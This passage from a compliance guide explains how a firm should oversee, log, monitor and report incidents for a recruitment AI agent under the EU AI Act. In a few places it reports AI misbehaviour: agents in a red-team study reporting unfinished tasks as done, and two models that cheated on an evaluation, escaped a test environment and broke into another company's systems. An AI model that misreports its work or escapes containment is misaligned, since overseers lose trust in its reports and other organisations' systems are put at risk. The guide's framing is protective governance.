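| Approval before the action | Rejections, payments, messages to outsiders | A technical hold on the action and enough time to decide | Delay, and reviewers who approve out of habit |
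| Live monitoring | Fast, frequent actions that people can correct, such as interview bookings | Alerts, a stop control and someone on duty | The first harmful actions happen before anyone reacts |
| Review afterwards | Reversible actions, and patterns that only many cases reveal | Good logs and a regular sample | It can't undo an irreversible action |

Reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards can reveal bias that a recruiter can't see in a single rejection. Someone who reviews 1,000 rejections, for example, can see that the agent rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones. However, later review can't protect an individual applicant from a wrong decision. If a reviewer finds on Friday that the agent wrongly rejected someone on Monday, the company can apologise and reopen the application, but by then the applicant may have accepted a worse job.

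Nannini and colleagues conclude that later review alone is not enough where an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In those cases they call for measures such as confirmation before high-impact actions. They don't read Article 14 as requiring prior approval of every action. For example, an email confirming receipt of an application is irreversible, but it can go out without a recruiter's approval because a mistake in it does little harm.

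Live monitoring works much better when a technical limit slows the agent down, because people take time to react. If someone needs six minutes to notice a fault and press stop, an agent that sends 50 emails a minute will already have sent 300. If the mail server limits the agent to 20 emails an hour, it will have sent about two.

The connected software should hold each action that needs approval, for the same reasons it should enforce other access limits, and the request should stay pending until the recruiter answers. If the system automatically approves unanswered requests after an hour, the agent will act without approval whenever the recruiter is in a long meeting. The approval screen should also show what will happen if the recruiter says no or does nothing, since an applicant can lose an interview slot because of a delay.

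An agent can keep working while one of its actions is held for human review. Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the held action, then rechecking them against current information once someone has decided. For example, while a recruiter considers whether to reject one applicant, the agent can book an interview for another. If the first applicant withdraws in the meantime, rechecking should prevent a pointless rejection.

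### How many approvals a person can handle

A firm can estimate the workload before it chooses a form of oversight:

review hours per day = actions per day × share held for approval × minutes per action ÷ 60

Suppose the recruitment agent takes 500 actions a day, and a proper check takes three minutes.

| Action | Number per day |
|---|---|
| Reading and summarizing applications | 300 |
| Changing an application's status | 120 |
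| Booking or moving interviews | 60 |
| Sending rejections | 20 |

If the company holds only rejections for review, a recruiter has to check 20 of the 500 actions (4%), which takes one hour at three minutes each. If it also holds status changes and interview bookings, there are 200 actions to check (40%), which takes ten hours, more than one person's working day. Checking all 500 would take 25 hours.

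If the only recruiter available has two hours for approvals, the stricter policy leaves 36 seconds for each of the 200 actions, and the 20 rejections get no more attention than the interview bookings. Holding 4% of actions would then protect applicants better, provided that someone reviews status changes the same day, while reversing them still helps.

The three minutes per check is an assumption, and the firm should time real checks, since reading a CV against a job description may well take longer. Busy days will also exceed the one-hour average. If the agent proposes 60 rejections on the day after a popular vacancy closes, checking them at three minutes each would take three hours. The register should record who helps on such days, or confirm that the extra rejections wait until the next morning.

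### How overload leads to automatic approval

A recruiter with two hours to review 200 requests from an agent will probably glance at each one and click "approve" rather than refuse the job, especially if the agent was right the last 50 times.

Experiments on automation support part of this account. In 1993 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers run a flight simulation and catch the faults that an automated monitor missed. When the volunteers also had to steer and manage fuel, after about 20 minutes they were much worse at catching these faults if the monitor's reliability was constant than if it varied. When watching for faults was their only task, they did it very well in both conditions. A recruiter who approves rejections between phone calls is closer to the volunteers who had several tasks.

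Training does not reliably prevent automation bias. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, which used another simulated flight task, some people followed an automated aid's wrong advice even though it contradicted their training and accurate instruments. Article 14(4)(b) only requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. A training slide about the bias is easy to produce, but it is weak evidence that overseers will resist it.

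Automation bias also appears in recruitment. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs with simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Nobody's job was at stake, so real recruiters might take more care, though they would also have less time.

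None of these experiments measured people approving an agent's actions from a long queue, so the firm needs to test its own review process. The approval rate alone won't show whether reviewers are checking the agent's decisions. If 1% of the agent's rejections are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, and a reviewer who never reads anything would approve 100%. At 20 rejections a day, the difference is one bad rejection a week. Decision times are more useful, because a reviewer who approves a rejection in four seconds can't have read the CV.

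The best way to check whether recruiters are reading applications is to add invented cases with a clear error, such as a rejection for lacking a licence that the CV plainly lists. Two a week gives the company 20 cases after ten weeks. A recruiter who catches 19 is reading the applications, and one who catches 6 is mostly approving out of habit. The company should tell recruiters that it runs such tests, but not which cases are invented. If they miss many, it should first look at their workload and the screen they use, and hold fewer actions for review if necessary.

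### Who takes the blame

Fink objects to relying on human oversight because officials may be formally accountable for decisions made with AI that they lack the understanding or time to influence. She calls this setting the human up for failure. Nannini and colleagues cite her warning that the overseer may become a "liability sponge".

The Harvard JOLT Digest, an online law publication, argues that a regulator who requires a task people can't reliably perform is in effect requiring them to breach their duty. It discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, where Uber settled with the victim's family while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The Digest also describes social workers who use predictive software. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a tragedy follows, or for the bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

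Effective oversight and fair responsibility arguably depend on nearly the same conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that an effective overseer can influence the system and its effects, has access to the relevant facts, controls their own actions, and has intentions that suit the role. The first three are enough for moral responsibility. A recruiter with a working stop control, a readable file and three minutes per case can fairly be held responsible for a careless approval. If the same recruiter has only 36 seconds per case, they lack proper access to the facts, so the oversight is not effective and the fault lies mainly with whoever set the workload.

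The Act places its oversight duties on the provider and the deployer. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to give overseers authority and support. Similarly, Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority considers the organisation that deploys an agent and decides its purposes still legally responsible under the GDPR for what the agent does with personal data.

This reply shows who ought to be blamed, but a court or an angry manager may still blame someone else. Article 14 doesn't protect a recruiter from dismissal or a claim under national law. The company can reduce the risk by naming the manager who sets the workload, giving recruiters a written right to pause the agent when the queue gets too long, and logging what recruiters could see when they made each decision.

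Fink also warns against using oversight to justify relaxing other safeguards. Article 14(2) supports her, since it directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has applied the Act's other requirements. If the risk register lists a recruiter's check as the remedy for biased ranking, it therefore has a gap unless the provider has also tested the ranking and reduced the bias. Fink thinks people are poor at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy and better at listening to the person affected, so the staffing company could make good use of a recruiter's time by assigning one to talk to applicants who dispute a rejection.

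### What an agent's log should hold

If an applicant complains in March about a rejection email she received in January, an ordinary application log might show that the agent's account called the email service at 10:42 and that the service accepted the message. That record helps an engineer check whether the email system was working, but no one can tell from it why she got the email or whether anyone approved it.

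Someone reconstructing the action needs the items below. Article 12 doesn't list them, but without them the log of an agent that acts on people probably couldn't serve the purposes in its paragraph 2.

| Item | What the agent's record should hold | What an ordinary application log often holds |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Who asked for what, and when | The account that connected |
| Instruction version | The versions of the system prompt, the recruiter's settings and the model | The software release |
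| Tool call | The tool and the exact values sent to it, such as the recipient and the text | The name of the function that ran |
| Data seen | The versions of the CV and job description, and anything the agent retrieved | Perhaps a file name |
| Permission | The account used and the rule that allowed the action | The account |
| Result | What the connected software returned | A success or error code |
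| Approver | Who decided, what the screen showed, what they chose and when, or that the action needed no approval | Nothing |

All entries for one task need a shared reference number, or nobody can connect the January email with the CV that led to it. The record also has to be complete from the start. As the reliability tests showed, running the agent again in March may give a different answer, so a second run doesn't prove what happened in the first.

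The result should come from the connected software, not the agent's own summary, because agents in the red-team study sometimes reported unfinished tasks as done. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working through a task, is also becoming a less reliable record.

General logging guides tend to cover the model better than the agent's actions. *Record keeping*, the appliedAI Institute's guide to Article 12, recommends recording inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and users' changes, and defining who may see the logs. This is a sound basis, but agent vendors should also log tool calls, permissions and approvals.

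The entry most often missing from firms' logs is the approver's. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider needs continuous records of people exercising authority over individual actions. Without them, it can show only that it designed oversight, not that oversight took place. They propose logging the notification the person received, the decision and the reasons for it. A recruiter who has to write reasons 20 times a day may just enter "OK" each time, so the company could offer a short list of reasons and require free text only when the recruiter overrules the agent.

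To grade this part of the register, the assessor can choose a rejection from several months ago and ask someone outside the project to fill in the right-hand items of that record using only the logs. If that person can't find the version of the job description, the log has a gap, however large it is.

### How long to keep the logs

Article 19 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) and Article 26(6) require keeping logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions covered by EU governance rules keep the logs as part of the records those rules already require.

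If applicants in a country have a year to bring a discrimination claim, a company that deletes its logs after six months may not have them when it needs to defend a decision. Engineers often set ordinary technical logs to be deleted even sooner, after 30 or 90 days, to save storage. A deployer that relies on such a setting will fail the Act's six-month minimum, which it could meet by lengthening the retention period.

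Both duties cover only logs under the firm's control. If the vendor hosts the agent, the staffing company may be able to view entries but not keep them. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, notes in its guide to Article 12 that a system's lifetime often exceeds the customer's subscription, which makes relying on the vendor's logs risky. The contract should let the company export its logs in a usable format, including after the subscription ends.

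### The conflict with data minimisation

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation allows a firm to use only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and a related principle limits how long it may keep that data. A complete agent log tends to conflict with both principles. If an agent logs 500 entries a day, each containing the text of a CV, the firm will have 65,000 entries after six months (about 130 working days). Those entries amount to a second applicant database, which more engineers than recruiters can open.

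Articles 19 and 26(6) refer to data protection law, but it is unclear how to reconcile the six-month minimum for keeping logs with data minimisation. A firm could read the reference as permission to delete all its logs early. It is safer to assume that the six-month minimum applies unless a specific rule requires a shorter period, and to apply minimisation mainly to what the logs contain.

The company can do much of this by pointing to data instead of copying them. A log entry can hold an applicant number and the version number of the CV, while the CV stays in the applicant database under its usual protection. But if the company deletes rejected applicants' files after three months, a log entry from January will refer to a CV that no longer exists by May. The company could keep a locked copy of the version the agent used until the log entry expires, or store only the facts that affected the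 decision, such as "forklift licence: not found". The second option holds less personal data, but it would hide cases in which the agent misread the CV.

An applicant may also ask the company to erase her data. The GDPR makes an exception where a legal obligation requires the company to keep the data, and this should cover the minimum retention period for logs once the Act's logging duties apply. Those duties do not apply to recruitment agents until 2 December 2027. A company that keeps logs before then, or for longer than the law requires, needs another justification, such as defending legal claims.

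Approval logs also contain personal data about recruiters. Decision times help detect an overloaded queue, but a manager could also use them to rank recruiters by speed, which would encourage the quick approvals the company is trying to prevent. The company can report these times by queue instead of by person, and open individual records only to investigate a specific decision.

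## Gaps in handling change, drift and incidents after launch

The evidence in a gap register describes an agent as it was when examined, but the agent can change afterwards without anyone at the firm deciding to change it. The Act sets out what the provider must then do in Article 43(4) on new assessments, Article 72 on monitoring, Article 20 on corrective action and Article 73 on serious incidents.

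### Why release records miss changes to an agent

Vendors usually offer a release procedure as evidence of how they handle change. An engineer proposes a change, the team tests it, and a manager approves the new version. This works for software that stays the same between releases, but an agent also depends on parts that can change at any time, some of which belong to other companies.

Suppose the vendor releases version 4.2 of the recruitment agent in January. In March, the supplier of the underlying model updates it. In April, the maker of the calendar software adds a function that lets the agent read managers' private notes. By June, the agent has saved 900 notes of its own about which applicants managers liked. The agent may now rank the same CV differently, but the vendor's records still list version 4.2 and the latest test report is from January.

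An update to a connected system can have the same effect. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a hospital where one vendor's system scores patients' risk before surgery and another vendor's system uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds after surgery. The first vendor recalibrates its system in a planned and documented update. Nobody changes the alarm system, but its alarms may now work less well.

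A release procedure may therefore score a 2 or 3 for the vendor's own code and still not cover most of what changes an agent. The analyst should ask separately how the vendor would find out that the model, a tool, an instruction or the memory had changed.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Most changes only require the provider to update its records. Under Article 3(23), an unforeseen change is substantial if it affects compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or alters the intended purpose, and a substantial change requires a new conformity assessment.

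It is unclear how much a change must affect compliance to count as a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to a change that "may affect" compliance, a lower threshold than the article's. The article takes precedence, but a cautious provider would check any change that could affect compliance. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product law, the test is whether there is a new type of hazard or a higher level of risk. As of June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification under the Act.

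Nannini and colleagues point out that the Blue Guide's test also assumes that someone supplies the modified product again, which does not happen when an agent changes while a customer is using it. For AI systems, however, Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires the provider to reassess a substantially modified system even if the current deployer continues to use it. Reassessment may take less work than it sounds, because under the Blue Guide a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

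Article 43(4) also makes an exception for systems that keep learning after launch. Their changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes, including the technical measures that keep the system compliant, so a general statement that the agent may be improved over time would not be enough.

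Article 3(23) gives similar room to any change that the provider planned in the assessment, including changes that are not learning, such as replacing the model. For example, the vendor could write that the agent may move to a newer version of the same model if it makes the same shortlisting decision on at least 95 of 100 test applications, and otherwise stays on the old version. A provider that plans for more changes has to do more testing before launch but reassess the agent less often later.

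### Foreseen adaptation, learning and drift

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways a running agent's behaviour can change. The third is the hardest form of behavioural drift, which is a gradual change in what an agent does in use without a planned new version.

| Kind of change | Example | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation the provider foresaw | The agent chooses among its listed tools or retrieves a job description | No substantial modification, if the provider tested and documented the behaviour and assessed its risks |
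| Learning after launch | The agent retrains its ranking function on recruiters' decisions | Possibly a substantial modification, unless the provider fixed the changes in advance |
| Drift nobody foresaw | The agent starts combining its tools to look up applicants' private lives | Possibly a substantial modification, but the provider may be unable to tell |

The same behaviour can belong in different rows depending on what the provider tested and documented before launch. Nannini and colleagues list memory that persists between sessions under unforeseen drift, but a provider that limits the memory and tests its effects has foreseen it.

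An agent's memory may also qualify for the allowance in Article 43(4) for systems that continue to learn. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and saved notes can have that effect. However, a vendor that claims the allowance would find it hard to deny that its agent learns when an authority asks about the duty to control feedback loops in Article 15(4).

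### Four changes to the recruitment agent

Model suppliers often offer both a fixed version and a name that always points to the latest one. If the vendor's agent uses that name, it changes on the supplier's schedule, possibly before anyone has tested it. CERRE gives the example of a vendor that swaps the model under a recruitment system and significantly alters its accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update. If it did not, but the new version performs the same on every test, the vendor has a good argument that the change doesn't affect compliance, provided it has the test results.

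**A new tool.** Replacing one calendar with another that has the same functions is probably routine, but adding web search is likely to be a substantial modification unless the vendor assessed it before launch. Web search brings in new data about applicants, a new route for prompt injection and new combinations with the email tool. Some agents can also find and connect to new tools while running. Nannini and colleagues warn that the conformity assessment may then describe a set of tools that no longer matches what the agent uses. A closed list of permitted tools prevents this if the connected software enforces it.

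No single note saved to an agent's memory changes the agent much, so there is no obvious day on which to ask whether the accumulated change is substantial. If the vendor set limits in advance, such as deleting all notes when a vacancy closes, memory growth within those limits is foreseen adaptation. If the vendor set no limits, and a comparison with a fresh copy of the agent shows that managers' old preferences now lower qualified candidates' rankings, the change probably affects compliance. Nobody decided to make that change, but the vendor would find it hard to disclaim responsibility because it designed the memory.

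Correcting a spelling mistake in an agent's instructions is routine, but other small edits can change how it treats applicants. Adding "prefer applicants who can start immediately" takes a minute and changes no code, yet it may disadvantage people with caring responsibilities. CERRE raises a similar case, in which a personnel department uses the vendor's own settings to adjust scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. If the vendor assessed the full range of those settings, the department is still using the system as assessed. A deployer that goes beyond the assessed range may become the provider. Free-text instructions have no such range, so the vendor should restrict what deployers can write or require a test of each new instruction.

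A series of small changes can add up to a substantial one. A CERRE paper suggests that the AI Office consider requiring a periodic check of their combined effect, while leaving routine updates outside the regime. Apple, Microsoft and other technology companies that benefit from light rules on updates gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. The check is a sensible precaution even if the Commission never requires it.

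### What drift studies have measured

The clearest measurements concern model updates. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around the code. An agent that passed this code straight to other software would have failed, though the drop doesn't mean the model had become worse at programming. Both versions are long out of date, but a vendor can still test updates this way.

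There is less evidence on drift that happens without an update. Nannini and colleagues cite Abhishek Rath's study of multi-agent systems, which proposes an "Agent Stability Index". Rath distinguishes semantic drift (agents move away from the original task), coordination drift (they stop working together well) and behavioural drift (they adopt unintended strategies). Nannini and colleagues conclude that this degradation is measurable but uneven over time, and that current monitoring isn't designed to detect it. Rath relied on simulation and theoretical modelling, so the study can't establish how quickly an agent drifts in a real office.

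Even a good test can't detect small changes with few runs. Suppose the agent completed 95% of test tasks before launch, and the vendor repeats the test each month. With 100 independent runs each time, the completion rate has to fall by about six percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 500 runs, it has to fall by just under three. Running the same application five times gives less information than running five different ones, so the drop needed in practice is larger.

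### Can an agent with untraceable drift meet the Act?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They point out that a conformity assessment covers a certain range of behaviour. The provider has to know when the agent leaves that range, because it may then need a new assessment. A provider that can't detect and describe the drift can't know this, and can't show that the agent still meets the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring. The agent is therefore not allowed on the market.

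This argument works against a provider whose agent can change in ways that matter and who has no means of noticing. Such a provider can't simply answer that nobody has proved any drift, because the Act requires it to demonstrate compliance. But other providers have good replies:

- They can remove the main sources of drift by fixing the model version, closing the list of tools and deleting memory after each vacancy.
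- They can measure results without explaining every cause. If rankings, errors and actions stay within tested limits, the provider has evidence of compliance. This works less well for rare failures, which may not appear in the data for months.
- They can enforce limits outside the model. An agent whose account can't send rejections can't drift into sending them, although its rankings may still change.

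Recital 128 treats automatic adaptation as a change that is exempt from reassessment only if the provider planned for it. A provider would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that drift is not a "change to an AI system" because nobody changed anything.

Nannini and colleagues say that a provider need not have solved these problems before launch, but must have identified them, documented how it reduces them and set up monitoring that detects when its measures fall short. On that reading, "untraceable" describes an agent without adequate monitoring, and ordinary random variation does not disqualify an agent. Meeting this standard is harder for systems made of several agents because, they find, validated methods for measuring drift in such systems do not yet exist.

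The paper also calls the requirements "already binding" and describes its conclusion as the current legal position. This was premature even in April 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply from August. They have since been postponed to December 2027, so a recruitment agent with untraceable drift doesn't currently breach them, though data protection and discrimination law already apply to it.

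The exemption for agents launched before December 2027 may allow them to drift a long way without coming under the high-risk rules. Recital 39 of the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, preserves the exemption as long as the system's design "remains unchanged", and memory that grows as the agent's makers intended arguably doesn't change the design.

#### Does the Act assume a stable product?

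More broadly, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes that people can draw a clear boundary around a system at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable and that responsibility falls to clearly defined roles. These assumptions may hold for much conventional AI, but they can easily fail when a system acts and adapts on its own.

The Act does anticipate some change, since it requires risk management and monitoring throughout a system's life and allows providers to plan for learning. The criticism is stronger when applied to the conformity assessment, which compares a system before and after an identifiable change. Gradual drift has no clear before and after, so the provider has to set dates and thresholds for the comparison. Providers also have a reason not to measure drift carefully, because careful measurement will reveal more changes that require action. An assessor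 should therefore treat a long period with no recorded drift as a reason to examine the measurements.

### A routine for monitoring an agent

Article 72 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems. The usual evidence is a dashboard of availability, response times and error messages. These metrics don't measure whether the agent's decisions are correct, so an agent that rejects the wrong people would still score well on all three if it ran quickly and reliably.

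Nannini and colleagues propose that providers should, at minimum, regularly save versions of the agent's state, continuously compare its behaviour with the behaviour they assessed, set up automatic alerts and have a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. For the recruitment agent, the vendor could save the following.

| Part | What to save | When |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and settings | At every change, with a daily check of the version in use |
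| Tools | Each tool's functions and permissions | At every change, with a nightly comparison against the connected software |
| Instructions | The full text, including the deployer's settings | At every edit |
| Memory | A copy, plus a record of additions and deletions | Weekly, and before any repair |

The vendor usually can't keep a copy of another company's model, so it should find out when the supplier plans to retire the version in use. Copies of the agent's memory contain personal data, so they need an expiry date, and deleting an applicant's data must include deleting it from those copies.

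The baseline is the agent's performance at the conformity assessment. The vendor then sets one threshold that triggers a review and another that stops the agent, as in these examples.

| Measure | Baseline | Review | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks completed, 500 runs a month | 96% | Below 93% | Below 90% |
| Shortlisting decisions that differ from the baseline, 100 fixed applications | 0 | More than 5 | More than 10 |
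| Shortlisting rate of applicants over 50, divided by that of younger applicants | 0.98 | Below 0.90 | Below 0.80 |
| Forbidden actions | None | The software blocks one | One succeeds |

Each month's figures should always be compared with the baseline, not the previous month's. If the completion rate falls by one point a month, no monthly comparison will show a three-point drop, but after a year the rate will have fallen 12 points. Figures from real use, such as the shortlisting rates, also change when different people apply, so reviewers have to rule that out before attributing a change to the agent.

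When a measure crosses the review threshold, an engineer compares the saved versions and restores one part at a time in a test copy. If removing the notes from the last three months brings back the old rankings, the memory is the likely cause. A named person then decides whether the provider had foreseen the change, whether it affects compliance or the intended purpose, and what to do. The decision and its reasons go in the file.

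The stop procedure needs a control that halts the agent in a safe state and a named person with authority to use it at any hour. Returning to the last good version is often the quickest way to recover, but it is impossible if the model's supplier has withdrawn that version. Recruiters may then have to screen applications themselves, so someone should check in advance that they can.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to believe its system no longer conforms must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and notify the authorities. A vendor that only records a failed threshold and waits for the next release would breach the duty to act immediately.

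For grade 3, the assessor can ask the vendor to change one part of a test copy, for example by adding a biased instruction, without telling the monitoring team. The routine works if the team notices, identifies the changed part and stops the agent in time.

### Serious incidents

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction involving an AI system counts as serious if it causes one of these outcomes, even indirectly:

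- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A recruitment agent is most likely to cause a "serious incident" by breaching fundamental rights obligations, for instance if it systematically rejects older applicants. The provider must report the incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets deadlines that run from the day the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

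| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are maximums. The provider must generally report as soon as it has established that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident, and it may send an incomplete report first. A widespread infringement is, broadly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states, so a vendor whose agent discriminates against applicants in several of them could have two days to report instead of 15. Under Article 73, providers of Annex III systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations.

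The European Commission has published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents, along with a reporting template. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft clarifies what counts as a serious incident and how the duty to report one interacts with reporting under other EU laws. One agent error can trigger several reporting duties. For example, if a staffing company's agent emails applicants' files to a stranger, the company may have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority.

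#### What an incident process for agents must add

An ordinary IT incident process starts with an outage or a security breach, but an agent can cause a serious incident while all the software works normally. For example, a recruiter might notice that the agent has been rejecting everyone whose CV mentions parental leave, even though no alarm has gone off. Complaints, reversed decisions and unusual rejection patterns must therefore also trigger the process.

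Under Article 26(5), the staffing company must immediately inform the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If the reporting period runs from when the company became aware, the vendor must report by 16 March at the latest. If the company spent ten days discussing the problem internally, the vendor would have only five days left to report. The contract should therefore name a contact who is available every day.

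The company should stop the agent and hold its waiting emails, but nobody should repair it yet. Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers who delete the agent's memory or rewrite its instructions could destroy evidence. They should first save the model version, tools, instructions, memory and logs, because a running agent will overwrite some of its own state.

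The team then has to find everyone the agent harmed. An agent can repeat a mistake in every application it handles, while a person may repeat it a few times before a colleague notices. The company can search the logs for all rejections that follow the same pattern and reopen them. The vendor has to check whether other customers run the same version, and its investigation must include a risk assessment and corrective action. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

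Rehearsing an invented incident is a good test. The assessor can time how long it takes to stop the agent, save its state, list the affected applicants and prepare a first report. A written plan that nobody has rehearsed earns grade 1.

#### The 2026 incidents at model companies

The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 about incidents involving their AI. In the best-known case, in July, two OpenAI models trying to cheat on their evaluation escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first documented case of its kind.

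The Commission's questions fall under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, not under Article 73. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from model companies, evaluate their models and impose fines. These cases therefore set no precedent for how national authorities will handle reports about high-risk systems. If a vendor's unreleased recruitment agent escaped from a test in the same way, Article 73 would probably not apply, because it covers only systems already on the EU market. The vendor's own incident process should still cover agents under test, since they can reach other companies' systems before launch.

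## Gaps in supplier information and in duties to affected people

When the staffing company investigates a bad rejection, it may need information from the vendor, which may need it from the company that made the model. The rejected applicant also needs information, most of which has to come from the staffing company. Firms usually have a vendor questionnaire to collect information from suppliers and a privacy notice to inform affected people, but many probably wrote both before they used agents.

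### What each supplier must pass on

| Supplier | Recipient | What the supplier must provide | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Agent vendor | Documentation of the model's capabilities, limits and integration | Article 53(1)(b) | 2 August 2025 |
| Maker of a tool or other component | Agent vendor | The information, technical access and help specified in a written agreement | Article 25(4) | 2 December 2027 |
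| Agent vendor | Deployer | Instructions for use | Article 13 | 2 December 2027 |

The later dates are those for Annex III uses such as recruitment.

Article 53 requires the model company to give vendors enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats, and information on training data. Documentation could meet that minimum without covering how the model behaves when it has access to a mailbox. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the model company can't fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone builds the model into a particular agent with particular tools.

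Those further down the supply chain therefore have to look for risks too. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on a report by the Future Society, Staes-Polet describes model companies mapping general routes to harm, with the work becoming more specific down the chain until the deployer's part is "just like filling in a form". This understates the work of a deployer that connects the agent to its own mailbox and files, because nobody further up the chain knows what those contain.

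Article 13 requires the instructions for use to cover, among other things, the tested level of accuracy, circumstances that may create risks, performance for particular groups where appropriate, changes planned in advance, oversight measures, and how to collect and read the logs. It doesn't name tools or access rights, although an agent's capabilities can't be properly described without them. An analyst who checks the instructions only against the wording of Article 13 may therefore overlook missing information about tools and access rights, which would be the most important omission.

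Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the vendor and its suppliers but gives the staffing company no right to see it. Makers of free, open-source tools are exempt, so a vendor that uses a free calendar connector has to do its own examination of the connector. A vendor that signs a three-year supply contract in 2026 should include the Article 25(4) terms now, since the duty will begin before the contract ends.

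### What a vendor questionnaire leaves out

In *The FRIA is coming* (FRIA stands for "fundamental rights impact assessment"), Kumar describes conversations with privacy, security and compliance teams. The teams could usually name the model, the vendor and the legal duties, but were much less certain what the system could access once connected to the firm's software. This is one person's experience, but it fits the questions that firms tend to ask vendors.

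| Subject | Usual question | What an agent assessment needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which model does the product use? | Every tool the agent can call, and the rights each tool requires |
| Limits | Do you have a responsible AI policy? | Which actions the software blocks, and which only an instruction forbids |
| Tested conditions | How accurate is the product? | The agent version, tools, languages and kinds of vacancy tested, with every failure |
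| Model changes | Do you have a release procedure? | Advance notice of a new model, with test results |
| Logs | Do you keep logs? | The fields recorded, how long they last and how to export them |

A vendor could answer every question in the middle column honestly and still leave the staffing company with no evidence above grade 1. The company can ask for the answers it needs in the contract:

- The vendor lists the agent's tools and permissions in an annex, and adds none without the customer's written consent.
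- The vendor gives 30 days' notice before changing the model, shares the results of an agreed test, and lets the customer stay on the old version for as long as it is available.
- The customer may test the agent in a separate copy, including with deliberately hostile documents.
- The customer can export complete logs during the contract and for six months afterwards.
- The vendor reports serious faults found at other customers within 24 hours.
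- The vendor supplies the facts needed to explain a decision within five working days.
- The vendor names every company that receives applicants' data, and nobody trains a model on the data without the customer's agreement.
- The vendor delivers instructions that meet Article 13 by 1 September 2027, which leaves three months to correct them.

These periods are starting points for negotiation, and the notice clause needs an exception for urgent security fixes. The vendor can promise 30 days' notice only if its own model supplier gives it at least that much, so the company should ask what notice the vendor receives.

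### When a supplier refuses

A vendor may not provide information because it is secret or because nobody has it. The deployer should find out which, because a confidentiality agreement can give it access to a test report only if the test was done.

If a vendor refuses to provide information that Article 13 requires, such as the conditions in which it tested accuracy, the refusal is evidence of non-compliance once the duties apply. The deployer can then complain to the national authority under Article 85. Until December 2027, the deployer's main leverage under the Act is its decision whether to buy.

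Data protection law already entitles the deployer to some information from its vendor. A vendor that hosts the agent normally handles applicants' data on the staffing company's behalf, so Article 28 of the GDPR requires it to allow audits and to provide the information needed to show that it meets its duties under that article. The company can use these rights to ask about security and subcontractors, but not to find out how often the agent shortlists the right person.

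For other missing information, the company can run its own tests or restrict the agent's rights. For example, if the vendor won't disclose how often the agent writes to the wrong person, the company can refuse it permission to send email. The register entry keeps its low grade until someone obtains evidence. If neither tests nor restrictions can make up for the missing information, the company should buy another product. Rebuilding the agent to fill the gap is risky because it can make the company the agent's provider.

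### What agent developers disclose

Public documents won't fill most of these gaps. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used, general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They looked for 45 items of information about each agent, or 1,350 in total, in public documents and correspondence with developers. They found nothing for 227 items (17%), including 135 of the 240 items on safety, evaluation and social impact (56%).

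| Type of agent | Agents | Safety items missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
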